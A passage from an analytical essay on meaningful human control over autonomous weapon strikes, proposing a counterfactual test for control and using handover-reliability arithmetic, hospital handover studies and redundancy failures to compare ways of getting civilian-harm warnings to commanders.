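The account is right that a pilot's presence in the cockpit proves very little. But an army can control a strike through its plan only if the facts behind the plan hold until the strike, or if somebody reports any changes before the pilot releases the bombs. If families move into the target compound after the briefing and cloud hides them from the pilot, the coordinates will still be correct, but the file's low estimate of civilian harm will be out of date. The account includes a similar concession about ground weapons, which meet changing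 situations at close range, and gives design a larger role in controlling them. The same problem arises with a static target whenever the people around it can move.

### A test for control

One can test for control without first settling whether an army "knew" something. The test is whether the attack would have changed in time if a fact that matters to it had been different. This is Nozick's idea of tracking with a deadline added. The test must require both that the army holds fire when there is danger and that it can attack when there is none, because otherwise an army that canceled every attack would pass.

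An organization's knowledge can be enough for control with respect to some facts but not others. The original grain-truck army fails for the number of trucks, the error rate and the dust. If it adds the dust sensor, it passes for dust but still fails for the number of trucks, because on a clear day it would launch whether there were 25 or 250. With 250 trucks, even a 1 percent error rate would produce 2.5 expected false identifications. It therefore makes little sense to call a weapon "under control" without specifying the facts to which this applies.

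An army can fail the test even when nothing goes wrong. If the original army launches on a clear morning over an empty road, it harms no civilians, but it would also have launched in dust and traffic. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks likewise hold that a control gap can exist long before it causes an accident.

A commander who ignores warnings is a harder case. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike fail the test, yet we would normally say that a person who ignores a warning is in control and to blame. We can distinguish them from the grain-truck commander by asking whether the attack would have changed if the commander had wanted to heed the warning. At Minab it would have, but the grain-truck commander had no warning to heed.

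Armies can run this test in exercises. The organizers could give the test office a realistic new finding about a weapon, tell nobody else, and see whether the finding changes a practice launch before its deadline. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system's designers must not make it impossible for users to check whether the system will let them do their duty. A manufacturer that withheld its test data from an army would make part of this check impossible.

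### Five handovers

Suppose a warning about dust has to go from the tester to a test office, then to the staff who write certificates, the training staff, the operator's unit and finally the commander. That makes five handovers. If each passes the warning on with a probability of 0.95, and the failures are independent, the chance that it reaches the commander is:

- 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 percent.

Almost a quarter of such warnings get lost, even though each handover works 19 times out of 20. If there is a second, independent route of the same length, the warning fails only when both routes lose it:

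- 1 − (1 − 0.774)² ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

This calculation assumes that someone has already combined the facts into a single warning. If nobody has, the commander needs separate reports on the error rate, the trucks and the dust. If each report travels by its own independent route of five handovers, it has a 0.774 chance of arriving, and all three arrive only about 46 percent of the time (0.774³).

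Hospital studies suggest that 0.95 is not pessimistic. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* measured how much information surgical staff left out when they handed over to a colleague mid-operation. They omitted 17 to 18 percent on average, though single handovers ranged from no omissions to about three-quarters of the information. An item with a 17 percent chance of being left out at each handover would have only about a 39 percent chance of surviving five. With a checklist, average omissions fell to between 12 and 14 percent. At 13 percent, the item would survive five handovers about half the time. These figures do not carry over directly to an army, because a warning that a weapon may kill civilians should be passed on more reliably than a routine item about a patient.

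People also forget what they have heard. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* reports a trial of a fixed structure for handing over sick children. Fifteen minutes after a handover, physicians remembered 16 percent more of the key information at the end of the trial than at the start.

The 95 percent figure for two routes assumes that they are independent, which they rarely are. Engineers do the same multiplication for machines with backup parts, and Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes how it has misled them. In 1996, the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it had generated a number too large to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over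 the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. A staff that trusted its backup routes too much might similarly dismiss a genuine warning.

Two routes for a warning through an army may start from the same report and end with the same busy commander. If the routes share the first and last of the five handovers and are otherwise independent, the warning gets through about 88 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if they are fully independent. If a secrecy rule keeps the report from leaving the test center, both routes fail every time.

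People, unlike spare engines, may also change their behavior when they know they have a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, because guards may share the same weakness, leave the work to one another, or take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. But Bunn points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments do not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. Similarly, a second route for warnings is probably usually worth having, even if it helps less than the multiplication suggests.

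A route for passing on a warning is useless if it is slower than the attack. If a warning has to go through five offices and each handover takes two minutes, it arrives after ten minutes. A munition that finds a truck and dives after six minutes will already have hit it, and a second route that also takes ten minutes would not help. Miller wants some weapons to wait between selecting a target and firing, so that people can stop them if new information arrives. A one-minute delay could save the truck if the operator is on the radio with the analyst, but not if the warning has to go through the five offices.

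Much of this delay is avoidable because some facts change slowly. The tester measured the classifier's error rate months before the launch. If the commander already has a rule against launching in dust near traffic, only the weather and traffic need to be reported on the day. With one handover each, both reports arrive about 90 percent of the time (0.95²). That is almost as reliable as sending the whole warning by two independent routes, and it takes two minutes if the analyst and operator report at the same time.

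### Three ways to arrange the knowledge

A person who knew every relevant fact and could stop the attack would do very well on the test, and could even notice a dangerous combination that nobody had planned for, such as an ordinary amount of dust on an unusually busy road. But full information is hard to get. If an attack depends on 20 facts and each reaches the commander with a probability of 0.95, the commander has all 20 only about 36 percent of the time. Considering each fact for 30 seconds would also take ten minutes per attack, or nearly 17 hours for 100 munitions. Relying on one fully informed person suits a single strike on a fixed target, with days to prepare.

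A commander with summary knowledge has less to learn. This commander knows the main conditions under which the weapon's certificate stops applying, can reach the tester and the analyst, and has the power to stop the attack. Apart from that power, the role resembles that of a ship's evaluator. For facts on the list of conditions, the commander can pass the test with one or two handovers. The commander can also handle some surprises. If the operator reports smoke, which is not on the list, the commander can hold the launch and ask the tester whether smoke matters.

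This arrangement fails if nobody notices the smoke, if the tester cannot be reached, if the attack is over in seconds, or if people have formal authority to stop it but cannot do so in practice. Miller distinguishes being physically able to override a weapon from having enough time and information to do so based on a reliable judgment. With three seconds of warning, a commander may be able to press a stop button but has no good way to decide whether to press it.

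Organizational knowledge alone can mean scattered facts, as in the original grain-truck army, or software that combines the facts and blocks dangerous launches. The first fails the test for every fact that mattered. The second can pass, and it may be the only arrangement that does for a very fast attack. It also needs no handovers between people on the day, and it can monitor 100 munitions as easily as one.

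An army that relies on its planning software for this knowledge is vulnerable to any change that the designers did not foresee. If an update to the classifier last week doubled its error rate in clear weather, but the software still uses the old figure, the army will go on launching as before. It therefore fails the test for the new error rate, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. A commander with summary knowledge might have heard about the update and asked whether anyone had repeated the trials.

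Armies can combine the last two arrangements. Software could block a launch within a fraction of a second, and a commander who knew which facts the software used, and how old they were, could stop launches it had allowed. Allowing a launch that the software had blocked should be harder. The Vincennes's officers were wrongly confident that the airliner was descending, and a commander who is equally sure of a mistake should at least have to learn why the software blocked the launch before overruling it.
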